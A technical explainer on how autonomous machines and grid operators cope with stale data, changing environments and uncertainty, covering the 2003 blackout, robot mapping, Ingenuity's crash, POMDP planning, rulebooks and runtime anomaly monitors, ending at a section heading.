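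FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron, had a different fault. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the control system moved the stalled software to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. The control room's paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw all its programs running. The alarms were still frozen, but the technicians did not ask the control room whether they worked.

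At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a brief fault on one of its high-voltage lines, but the operator dismissed the report because the company's own tools showed nothing. Between 15:05 and 15:41, that line and two others touched overgrown trees and disconnected while carrying less than their rated load, and no alarm sounded. Operators first told the technicians about the alarm problem at 15:42. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability body, NERC, faulted the operators for not recognising the alarm failure although no new alarm had come in since 14:14.

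FirstEnergy's meters worked all afternoon, and its system kept sending correct data to MISO and neighbouring utilities. Its operators lacked only a sign that the alarm system had failed. They received no alarms, which is also what would have happened if the grid had been healthy. Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not have this function.

Working software would have given the operators a good estimate of the grid's state and time to act on it, but it might not have prevented the blackout. The investigators' simulations showed that after the first of the three lines failed, the grid could no longer survive certain further losses without overloading. A contingency analysis would have revealed this about an hour before the collapse. But MISO did receive signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, and its operators missed them, partly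 because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to.

### How a robot's map goes out of date

A robot's software uses its map to predict what the sensors should read, just as grid software uses its list of connected lines, but the map goes out of date in more ways. Kunze and colleagues sort the changes by speed. Some things move while the robot is looking at them, furniture and parked cars move between visits, and over months plants grow and surfaces wear. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Long-term Autonomy* that some changes are also regular and others random. For example, a robot can learn when a corridor will be crowded, but not the exact path each person will take.

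Conditions also affect the sensors. Cameras depend on light, and fog degrades both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Radar copes better with fog, but its data are hard to interpret. Learned models have been trained on few foggy images. Yan and colleagues cite a count that found one foggy picture among the 328,000 in COCO, a widely used training collection.

A fixed map can be enough indoors. The STRANDS robots of Hawes and colleagues used a fixed laser map because walls dominate offices and care homes. The robots also reset their position whenever they docked to recharge, so drift could build up only between charges. Their longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

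### Teach and repeat

Outdoors, where there are few walls, many field robots use a method called *visual teach and repeat*. A person first drives the robot along a route, and the robot stores a local map at regular distances, which it measures from its own motion. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2026), each local map is one picture together with its *features*, which are small distinctive patterns such as corners.

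The robot can repeat the route without calculating where it is in the world. It picks the local map for the distance it has travelled and matches the stored features to its current view. If most of them appear 30 pixels further right than in the stored picture, the robot is pointing too far left or has strayed to the left, and it steers right until the shift disappears. Wrong matches tend to give different shifts, so the software uses the most common one.

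Visual teach and repeat works well over short periods. In *Visual Teach and Repeat for Long-Range Rover Autonomy*, Furgale and Barfoot (2010) tested a version that linked overlapping local maps, in a city and in the Canadian High Arctic. Their rover drove more than 32 km without satellite positioning, 99.6% of it autonomously. The main limit was sensitivity to light, according to a review of such trials in *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests* (2021).

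If a robot replaces its map with the newest pictures on every run, errors accumulate, because the robot is never exactly on the taught path and each new map is slightly offset from the last. Field engineers have called this the "photocopy of a photocopy" problem.

### Several experiences of one place

A safer approach is to keep the original map and add to it. When the robot's view of a place no longer matches anything stored, it saves that view as a further *experience* of the place. A view at dusk may have too little in common with the noon map to match it directly, but the robot can match it to a view saved in late afternoon, which in turn matches the noon map. Some systems also give priority to the original teaching run, so that errors do not build up from one match to the next.

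In one field test, a robot drove more than 140 km over eleven days in a Canadian gravel pit, 99.6% of it autonomously and some of it at night. Another trial, reported in 2018, lasted 100 days and covered day, night, winter, spring and summer. According to *Kilometer-scale autonomous navigation in subarctic forests*, that trial showed that the method copes with the seasons only if the robot repeats the path faster than the scene changes. A robot stored over the winter would lack the intermediate observations that link the autumn scene to the spring one.

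### Maps made of cycles

A robot can also use the fact that much of the change repeats. *Frequency Map Enhancement* treats the visibility of each feature as an average plus a sum of regular cycles:

p(t) = p₀ + Σ aⱼ cos(2πt ÷ Tⱼ + φⱼ)

Here p(t) is the chance that the feature is visible at time t, and p₀ is its long-run average. Each cycle has a period Tⱼ, such as a day or a week, a strength aⱼ, and a phase φⱼ that sets when it peaks. The software records when the feature was visible, uses Fourier analysis to find the strongest cycles, and drops the others. A feature with p₀ = 0.5 and a daily cycle of strength 0.4 that peaks at noon has a 90% chance of being visible at noon and a 10% chance at midnight. A plain average would give 50% at both times. If parked cars hide the feature on working days, a weekly cycle accounts for that too. Before each run, the robot loads the features that are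 most likely to be visible at that hour, according to the formula.

Halodová and colleagues compared this method with seven other ways of managing a map. In the late 2010s, a tracked robot drove a short loop in a Czech forest park 178 times over three months, by day and by night, in weather from cloudless to light rain. The researchers then ran the 5,696 pictures through each method and compared the calculated shifts with shifts that people had marked by hand. The frequency method was the most accurate. A simpler scheme that scored features on past performance came second, and replacing the map on every run did surprisingly badly.

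The two leading methods replaced 5% of the features after each run, and both worked best when they penalised features only for wrong matches, not for going unseen. This makes sense where day and night alternate, because a feature that the camera cannot see in the dark will be useful again in the morning.

The researchers tested the frequency method only on replayed pictures, so it never steered the robot. Three months is also too short to learn a yearly cycle, and the formula cannot predict one-off events such as a felled tree.

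### Learned features

The methods described so far rely on features that programmers defined by hand, which match poorly when the light changes. Gridseth and Barfoot (2021), in *Keeping an Eye on Things*, trained a neural network to choose the features instead. They used pairs of pictures taken at the same place at different times, and adjusted the network until its features led to the correct change in the robot's position. They calculated that change from the features with conventional geometry, because an earlier network that went straight from pictures to position had not worked well on new paths. The training pictures came from a robot that had used the older method of stored experiences in 2016 and 2017.

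In August 2021 the researchers taught a robot a 265-metre path at midday. Using that single map, it repeated the path 40 times between 3 a.m. and 10:30 p.m. without intervention, with a typical error of about 5 centimetres. It also completed all 26 runs on a second route, which passed partly through areas missing from the training data. On that route it lost its place in the map only at night, for a total of 29 metres out of 20.6 km, and used motion estimates to cover those stretches. On one run it strayed about 1.5 metres from the path. With hand-designed features, the software could not locate the robot at the start of eleven of the runs. The robot drove 35.5 km in total over four routes.

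The researchers tested each route within days of teaching it, so these drives showed resistance to changing light rather than to changing seasons. The evidence on seasons comes from stored images. When the researchers matched a snowy mid-February scene to a map from two weeks earlier, their network found 112 good matches, while three other networks found between 2 and 4. However, they had trained their network on that path and acknowledged that this limits the comparison.

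Deep snow also changes the shape of the ground, and better camera features cannot correct for this. *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary trials with lidar and radar on routes taught 4, 44 and 113 days earlier. Lidar localization was more reliable when the software deleted the points on the ground. Radar localization sometimes failed when the vehicle pitched or rolled steeply, even with a recent map.

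### Ingenuity's last flight

All these methods need recognisable features in their surroundings. Ingenuity's engineers designed its camera tracking for flat, pebbly ground and a test programme of up to five flights in 30 days, but the helicopter flew 72 times in almost three years.

The sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, in May 2021, showed that a filter can fail even when the sensors work. About 54 seconds after take-off, the camera system lost one picture, and every later picture had the wrong timestamp. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, a one-frame timing error would misplace every rock by 13 centimetres. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target, helped by a controller designed with a wide margin for error and software that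 ignored the camera in the final moments of descent.

By December 2023 Ingenuity had reached a region of smooth sand ripples. NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* records that tracking worked poorly there and the landing was rough. SpaceNews reported that on the next flight poor tracking triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for.

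Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the team determine the helicopter's location. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), from NASA JPL, which built the helicopter, gives the most likely sequence of events. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter had landed on the slope of a ripple with too much sideways speed, and the jolt had snapped all four rotor blades. The investigators could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous landing broke the blades just before touchdown.

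The helicopter's filter can work for only a short time without its camera. In a rough calculation, if its tilt estimate is wrong by one degree, it counts part of Martian gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.065 metres per second squared. Over 12 seconds, this adds almost 0.8 metres per second to the error in sideways speed, more than the design limit of about 0.5 metres per second at landing.

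In both the helicopter and the control rooms, figures stayed in use after the process that kept them accurate had stopped. MISO's model still showed a dead line as in service, FirstEnergy's charts stayed at their last readings, and Ingenuity's velocity estimate kept running without enough corrections. A stale figure looks the same as a fresh one, so people and controllers rely on it just as much. A time stamp beside each reading would have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen charts, and with a test alarm every few minutes, a missed test would have warned operators that the alarm system had failed.

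A warning would have been more useful to FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio than to the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, because the operators could have read the raw data by hand and asked neighbouring grid operators for more. On Ingenuity's 71st flight, the software did respond to the tracking trouble by landing, but a safe landing requires a good estimate of velocity. The investigators therefore recommended navigation systems that can cope with featureless ground.

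## Planning when outcomes are uncertain

A planner has to choose an action even though the present is uncertain, despite good estimates, and the future is more so. Engineers usually state this problem as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state after each action, and the cost of each step. The solution is a policy that gives an action for every state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If old batteries drain faster, a robot model that tracks only battery charge breaks this assumption, and adding the battery's age to the state fixes the problem.

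The best policy has the lowest average total cost. Gammelli and colleagues show how to calculate it backwards from the end of the task with the Bellman equation:

J(x) = min over actions u of the average of [cost of this step + J(next state)]

J(x) is the lowest average cost still to come from state x. Once the planner has J for every state it could reach next, it only has to compare the actions available now.

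All of this assumes that the machine can read the state directly, which sensors seldom allow. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops the assumption. It adds the probability of each sensor reading in each state, and the planner works from a *belief*, a probability for every possible state. After an action a and a reading o, the new belief is:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ η

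The sum predicts the next state, P(o | s′, a) corrects the prediction with the reading, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the same predict-and-correct cycle as in state estimation. In planning, an action can also be worth taking for its information alone. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the example of a car that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what the other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result.

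### A corridor that may be blocked

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the far end of a corridor that is clear with probability 0.7. The direct route takes 2 minutes if the corridor is clear and 20 if it is blocked and the robot has to back out and find another way. A detour always takes 6 minutes. The direct route averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 minutes, so the detour is faster on average.

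The robot can also check the corridor first, which takes half a minute and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The check will read "clear" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In that case the belief that the corridor is clear rises to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 95%, and the direct route now averages 2.8 minutes. If the check reads "blocked", the belief falls to about 21%, and the robot should take the detour. The average for the whole plan is:

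0.5 + 0.66 × 2.82 + 0.34 × 6 ≈ 4.4 minutes

The check is a better choice than either route, although it moves the robot no closer to its goal. A planner that scored actions only by immediate progress would never choose it.

| Plan | Average time (minutes) | Chance of a 20-minute delay | Longest possible time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go directly | 7.4 | 30% | 20 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
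| Check once, go directly if clear | 4.4 | 3% | 20.5 |
| Check again after a clear reading, go directly if both are clear | 4.6 | 0.3% | 21 |

A second check takes half a minute and saves less than that on average. The other two columns matter for planners that optimize something other than average time.

### Limiting the probability of failure

Many planners for robots among people look for the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of a collision below a limit δ at every step:

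P(collision at step t) ≤ δ, for every t

In the corridor example, we can treat the 20-minute delay as the failure. If we limit the probability of failure to 5%, the robot can check once. A 1% limit rules out that plan, and the best choice is then to check twice, which adds 12 seconds per trip. This assumes that the two checks err independently.

Small risks add up over a long run, so *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) sets one risk tolerance for a robot arm's whole task and divides it among the planning cycles. An arm that replans ten times a second goes through 288,000 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so a 1% tolerance for the shift leaves an average of about one in 29 million for each cycle. No practical test could confirm a risk that small, so the figure depends on the assumed distribution of the sensor errors.

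Even ordinary risk estimates can be badly wrong when a planner's inputs are less accurate than stated. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a wheeled robot driving 36 metres among pedestrians and misstated the accuracy of its position estimates and its predictions of the pedestrians. In the densest crowd, with both accuracies overstated, the planner estimated a collision risk of 0.09% per time step, but the robot was within collision distance of a pedestrian in 4.8% of time steps. A laser sensor that became less accurate with age would cause the same kind of error if its settings were not updated.

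Assuming more uncertainty did not reliably help. When the researchers understated only the accuracy of the predictions, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs, up from 88%, but took 57 seconds instead of 47. When they understated both accuracies, it drove faster again and success fell to 67%. The cause is *probability dilution*. Spreading a pedestrian's possible positions over twice the area halves the probability at each spot, so a path straight through the crowd can meet the risk limit. Risk limits are therefore only as reliable as the error estimates behind them, and padding those estimates is not a safe substitute for checking them.

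### Planning for the worst case

A planner can also do without probabilities. It takes a set W of things that might happen and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

min over u of [max over w in W of cost(u, w)]

Planning for the worst outcome always selects the detour in the corridor example, even if the corridor is clear 99% of the time. A less cautious method plans for the worst plausible probabilities instead. If the chance p that the corridor is clear is only known to lie between 0.5 and 0.9, checking once takes 7.9 − 5p minutes on average, which is at most 5.4 minutes. Checking is therefore faster on average than the detour for every p in that range, and it would be for any p above 0.38.

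*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the one estimated from data, and accepts a position only if the collision probability stays within the limit under the worst of them. The guarantee covers only the distributions in this set. A set that is too small leaves out real conditions, while one that is too large leaves the machine hardly able to move.

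### Replanning at short intervals

Long plans go out of date quickly, so most robots plan a short way ahead and keep starting again. Control engineers call this *model predictive control*. At each instant the software solves

minimise h(x_N) + Σ g(x_k, u_k), for k = 0 to N − 1

where g is the cost of each step and h is a cost for the state in which the plan ends. The machine carries out only the first action, measures its new state and solves the problem again. Each new measurement corrects the errors of the last plan.

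A machine that plans only a short way ahead can notice a danger too late to avoid it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a braking rate of 4.5 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If its plan covers only the next second, it doesn't consider an obstacle until it is 15 metres away, and even if it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 9.5 metres per second. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy in which every short plan must end in a state from which the machine can carry on safely. For a car, this could be a standstill. Many fallback controllers use the same idea.

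The simplest form of replanning also undervalues information, because each plan is a fixed sequence that cannot change in response to later readings. In the corridor, "check, then go directly" takes 7.9 minutes as a fixed sequence and "check, then detour" takes 6.5. The replanner therefore always chooses the 6-minute detour without checking.

### The grid's version: surviving any single loss

Power engineers plan for the worst case over a list. Under the *N−1 rule*, operators must run a grid of N components so that it survives the sudden loss of any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. For power flows, the rule requires that

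|flow on line ℓ after losing k| ≤ limit of line ℓ, for every component k and every remaining line ℓ

and operators apply similar conditions to voltage and stability.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 400 megawatts. If they carried 1,200 megawatts in total, the loss of one would push 600 onto each of the others. The grid must be able to survive the loss of any one line, so the three may carry at most 800, which leaves the remaining two exactly at their limits after a loss. The grid is then safe for the moment but no longer meets the rule, because another loss would put all 800 megawatts on one line. Operators have to reduce the flow to 400 by starting power stations inside the city or, as a last resort, cutting off customers. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American rules gave operators 30 minutes to restore the margin, but those in Ohio did not know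 that afternoon that they had lost it.

The N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single component, doesn't account for how likely each loss is, so a line in the path of a storm counts the same as one in fair weather. Because the rule covers only single losses, many operators also check likely pairs, such as two lines on the same towers. They cannot check every pair, because a grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million.

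### Rules in order of rank

The National Science Foundation wanted autonomous systems to respect legal and social rules, which often conflict with each other and with the task. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules, and used the method on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. If a planner instead gave each rule a weight and added everything up, enough saved time could outweigh a collision.

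Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly a plan breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more badly. A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, such as protecting property and protecting animals.

Software can rank a rule only after someone has expressed it as a number. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does this for parts of the UK Highway Code. To apply the code's advice that drivers adapt their speed to the conditions, the software calculates a safe speed for the scene and records a violation if a candidate action exceeds it. It handles following distance similarly, but covers only some of the situations in which a driver should give way.

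*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example with invented probabilities. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car's first priority is avoiding pedestrians, and its second is keeping to the lane. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both and are not ranked against each other.

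| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed (metres per second) | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 15 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | None | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep speed, move 1 metre over | 0 | None | Lane keeping |

A self-driving car that slows gently near pedestrians is ten times as likely to have a collision as one that carries on, because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Which plan the car follows depends on how its designers measure risk. If they accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, since that plan breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard, or moves over if they also allow it to leave its lane by a metre. If they consider only the worst case and accept impacts of just under 15 metres per second, the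 car slows gently, because the likelihood of an impact doesn't count.

Without some tolerance, the top rule would override all the others, and the car would brake hard for every group on a pavement. But a tolerance that looks small for one encounter may be far too large over months of driving. A car that passed ten such groups a day, with a 0.1% risk of hitting a pedestrian each time, would hit one about every 100 days on average.

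When no plan satisfies every rule, a planner using a rulebook selects one that breaks the lower-ranked rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls this a *necessary violation* and gives the example of swerving into the wrong lane to reduce harm. The ranking can change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for self-driving software, suggests that an ambulance on duty may rank progress above staying on its side of the road.

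German law settles some of these conflicts differently. According to TU Braunschweig (2023), the Road Traffic Act gives human life the highest priority in an unavoidable accident and forbids any weighting by personal characteristics. The car must also switch to a condition of minimal risk if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules. If a van blocks the lane beside a solid line, a rulebook could let the car cross the line as a minor violation, but the German provision, taken literally, would require it to stop. The provision is easier to check, but a car that follows it will get stuck more often.

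### How the computation grows

The corridor has two states and a handful of plans, but real problems are far larger. If n quantities describe the state and each can take M values, the Bellman equation has to cover Mⁿ states at every step. Six quantities with 100 values each give a trillion states. Partial observation adds a second kind of growth, in the number of possible sequences of actions and sensor readings. With 3 actions and 100 possible readings, there are 300 possibilities for each step and about 6 × 10²⁴ for ten steps. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) calls the first problem the curse of dimensionality and the second the curse of history.

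According to Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021), researchers long considered POMDPs impractical for robots, until planners began to sample possible futures instead of working through all of them. One such planner, DESPOT, draws a fixed number of random scenarios and searches only the branches they reach. With 500 scenarios, the ten-step problem shrinks to at most about 30 million branches. Engineers also split planning into levels. One planner picks waypoints or schedules tasks, as Kunze and colleagues report for the STRANDS robots, and another works out the motion between them.

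Sampling can miss rare events, which is a problem for long operation. If an event has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a scenario, 500 random scenarios will miss it about 95% of the time. The planner then acts as if the event were impossible, even though it is in the model. Engineers can deliberately sample dangerous events more often, but only if they have listed them.

Recent planners have mostly attacked the cost of computing:

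- Planning further ahead takes many more samples. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) reduces the need by calculating part of the belief exactly with formulas and sampling only the rest.
- *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) addresses a weakness of planners that summarise the belief before feeding it to a neural network. Suppose two doorways each have a 50% chance of being blocked. If exactly one is blocked, a look at the first settles which way to go, but if either both or neither are, the same look may show that there is no way through. A summary that lists each doorway separately is identical in both cases.
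- *Macro-actions*, which bundle many small movements into one choice, reduce the number of beliefs to consider. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) instead extends ordinary motion planning to prepare different responses to different readings, though it does not aim at very large problems.
- The planner that Serfling and colleagues built compares 400 candidate movements 20 times a second, while accounting for doubt about both the robot's position and the pedestrians' paths. In the densest simulated crowd it reached the goal in 78% of runs, against 50% for a planner that treated the robot's position as certain. It ran on a powerful desktop graphics card, which a small field robot could not carry.

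### Events missing from the model

More computation does not help a planner handle an event that is missing from its model. Suppose cleaners sometimes leave the corridor floor wet. A robot that drives onto it slides against a wall and waits 10 hours for somebody to free it. The model has only two corridor states, "clear" and "blocked", and the robot checks for obstacles, so it classifies a wet corridor as clear 90% of the time.

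If the floor is wet on 2% of trips, the check-first plan averages about 15 minutes, although the planner still calculates 4.4. The detour takes 6 minutes and would be the better choice even if the floor were wet on only one trip in 340. At that rate, a robot making ten trips a day would encounter a wet floor about once every 34 days, so it could complete a successful month-long trial with the wrong plan.

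Experience alone does not correct this, because the belief formula redistributes probability only among the listed states. After the accident, the software can only treat the 10-hour trip as an unusually bad case of "blocked". Engineers could add a state called "something else", but they would also have to specify how bad it would be and what the sensors would read in it. The detour may have unknown hazards too, so they would have to assign it much the same risk, and the ranking of the plans would hardly change.

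Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian case has a gap of this kind. It drew on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla steered around somebody who had fallen in its path, crossed into the other lane and hit an oncoming car. The worked example contains no oncoming traffic, so moving over by a metre violates only the lane rule. If the model included the oncoming car, a planner using the same ranked rules could reject the swerve.

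Some planners look for signs that their model is incomplete. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, simulated a delivery robot that asks a person for approval before certain actions. If the person approves opening a closed door only half of the time, the software treats this as a sign that its model is missing something and searches unused sensor data for a feature that explains the difference, such as the size of the door. In the simulation, the robot found the missing features and needed less help afterwards. The method works only if the sensors already record the feature, so a robot that cannot detect water could not learn that a refusal was due to a wet floor.

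*Tru-POMDP* (2025) starts from the same limitation, that a POMDP requires a full list of states, actions and observations and so suits only closed problems. It proposes an "open-ended" version that plans over a tree of hypotheses about the world. This adds to the list while the robot is working, but a hazard missing from every hypothesis still has no effect on the plan.

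## Recognising unfamiliar situations

A planner cannot detect that its own model no longer fits, so engineers add a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the running system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The monitor doesn't need to identify the event. In the wet corridor, it would only need to detect that the floor looks unlike any in the robot's records, and the robot could then slow down or ask for help.

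Most monitors reduce their observations to a single number, the score, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. They differ in what the score measures.

### Unusual inputs

The most direct score measures how far the present readings lie from the data on which engineers built the system. Separate limits on each sensor miss odd combinations, so a common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes account of how readings normally vary together. For two readings x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation r, it is:

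d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Suppose a field robot draws more power when it drives faster, with a correlation of 0.9. If power and speed are both 2 standard deviations above average, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 4.2, which is ordinary. If power is 2 above and speed 2 below, perhaps because the wheels are deep in mud, d² is 80, even though neither reading would look remarkable by itself.

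A camera image contains millions of numbers, so monitors usually measure its distance from familiar images using the internal features of a neural network. Other monitors use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning.

These scores measure how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. A car wrapped in purple film may score as unusual though it is harmless, while a flooded lane at dusk may score as familiar because it can look much like wet asphalt. Learned scores can also be wrong about what is unusual. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The networks assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

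### Disagreement and failed predictions

Engineers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs are similar where the data constrained the models and tend to diverge elsewhere. If five models output steering angles of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, the standard deviation is less than a tenth of a degree. If they output 2, −5, 8, 0 and 5 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees but the standard deviation is 4.4, and the car should not act on the average.

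Models trained on the same data have the same gaps. If no training picture showed standing water, all of them might classify a flooded lane as smooth road. Models can also disagree harmlessly, as when some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

A third kind of monitor waits for the result of an action and compares it with the prediction. A robot that commands 1 metre per second and measures 0.6 is probably slipping, whatever the reason. Small errors need accumulating before they stand out from noise. A standard method keeps a running sum:

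S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5), with an alarm when S exceeds 5

Here z is the latest prediction error, measured in standard deviations. When nothing is wrong, the sum keeps falling back to zero and gives a false alarm about once in 930 steps. If slipping shifts the average error by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about ten steps.

Testing a machine's predictions against what happens requires no examples of hazards, but it works only after the machine has acted. For example, a car would have to drive into the water on a flooded road to learn how deep it is.

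### Records of past help

A machine can also learn where its abilities end from the people who supervise it. The competence-aware systems that Basich and colleagues study choose a level of autonomy along with every action. There are four levels:

- A person performs the action.
- The robot asks for approval first.
- The robot acts while a person watches, ready to override it.
- The robot acts alone.

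Designers can forbid some levels for some actions, for legal or ethical reasons. Within those limits, the planner uses the record of approvals, refusals and overrides to find the level with the lowest average cost. Suppose a person takes 1 minute to answer a request and 5 minutes to perform the action, which they must do after a refusal. If they approve with probability p, asking takes 1 + 5(1 − p) minutes of their time on average. That is 1.5 minutes if they have approved nine requests out of ten. If they have approved only one in ten, it is 5.5 minutes, so the robot should hand over the action without asking.

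Basich and colleagues define *competence* as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the robot knew its supervisor's responses perfectly. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and its supervisor, and a nervous supervisor who overrides safe crossings will lower it.

The record is useful for recognising situations in which the robot has needed help before. It is much less useful for new ones, because the robot sorts its experiences by how it describes each situation. In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot describes a pedestrian crossing only by the number of vehicles nearby. If the crossing floods when there is no traffic, the software looks up its record for quiet crossings, which may contain hundreds of approvals and no refusals.

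### Scenes that make no sense

Sometimes every object in view is familiar and only the combination is unfamiliar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a truck carrying traffic lights and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. A detector that works correctly will report the traffic lights on the truck, and a car may brake for them. The researchers turned the output of a simulated car's object detector into text and asked a language model whether anything in the scene could mislead the car.

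Giving a large language model a text description of the scene brings in general knowledge that no driving dataset contains, but the description omits whatever the detector missed, and large models are slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two models. A small model turns each scene into a list of numbers and compares it with those of earlier normal scenes. Only if the scene stands out, a larger model assesses whether the machine should react, while the planner keeps its fallback options open. The quick comparison detected anomalies better than large models that reasoned through each scene in words.

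### Failure detectors for learned policies

Robot arms increasingly run on policies learned from human demonstrations, which output a movement for any image, familiar or not. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two detectors to catch these policies' failures. Such a policy plans a short sequence of movements and replans before finishing it, so consecutive plans overlap in time. The first detector measures how much the overlapping parts differ, because a failing policy often changes its plan abruptly. It misses failures in which the plans are consistent but wrong, so the second detector shows video of the run to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, the two together caught 18% more failures than either alone.

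Failures are difficult to collect for training. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) trained detectors on successful runs only and compared many scores for detecting failure on simulated and real robot arms. Scores learned by a separate network were the most consistently effective. Gu and colleagues (*SAFE*, 2025) used failed runs as well, and trained a detector on the internal signals of large general-purpose policies. Tested with three such policies on tasks absent from its training, the detector outperformed the alternatives. The internal signs of failure thus carry over between tasks to some extent, which matters for robots that will face untested tasks.

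Researchers have to include many failed runs to test a detector. Failures are much rarer in months of operation, so even if the detector's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A monitor catches 95% of these moments and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 10,000 moments it gives 0.95 correct alarms on average and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

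0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.94%

If the monitor makes one check per second, it raises an alarm about every 100 seconds, and operators will soon ignore it. In a laboratory test where half the cases are failures, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms in the field to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.0095%.

Waiting for three alarms in a row is much less effective when false alarms tend to repeat. If false alarms were independent, 99% of these triple alarms would be right, and the monitor would still catch 86% of the unfamiliar situations that last long enough. But a low sun that causes one false alarm is still there a second later. If a false alarm repeats half of the time, only about 3% of the triple alarms are right. Waiting also delays the response by two seconds, in which a vehicle at motorway speed travels about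 60 metres.

Knowing the circumstances helps more. If a roadworks schedule shows that a stretch of road has a one in ten chance of being closed tonight, 91% of the same monitor's alarms there are correct.

Responding to a monitor's alarms can be worthwhile even if most of them are false, provided the response causes little disruption. If 0.94% of alarms are correct, the harm prevented by responding to a correct one must be more than about 106 times the disruption caused by each response. Easing off the accelerator may meet that test where stopping in a motorway lane doesn't. Small disruptions also add up across a fleet, as they did in San Francisco when Waymo cars held up traffic during a power outage in December 2025.

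### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

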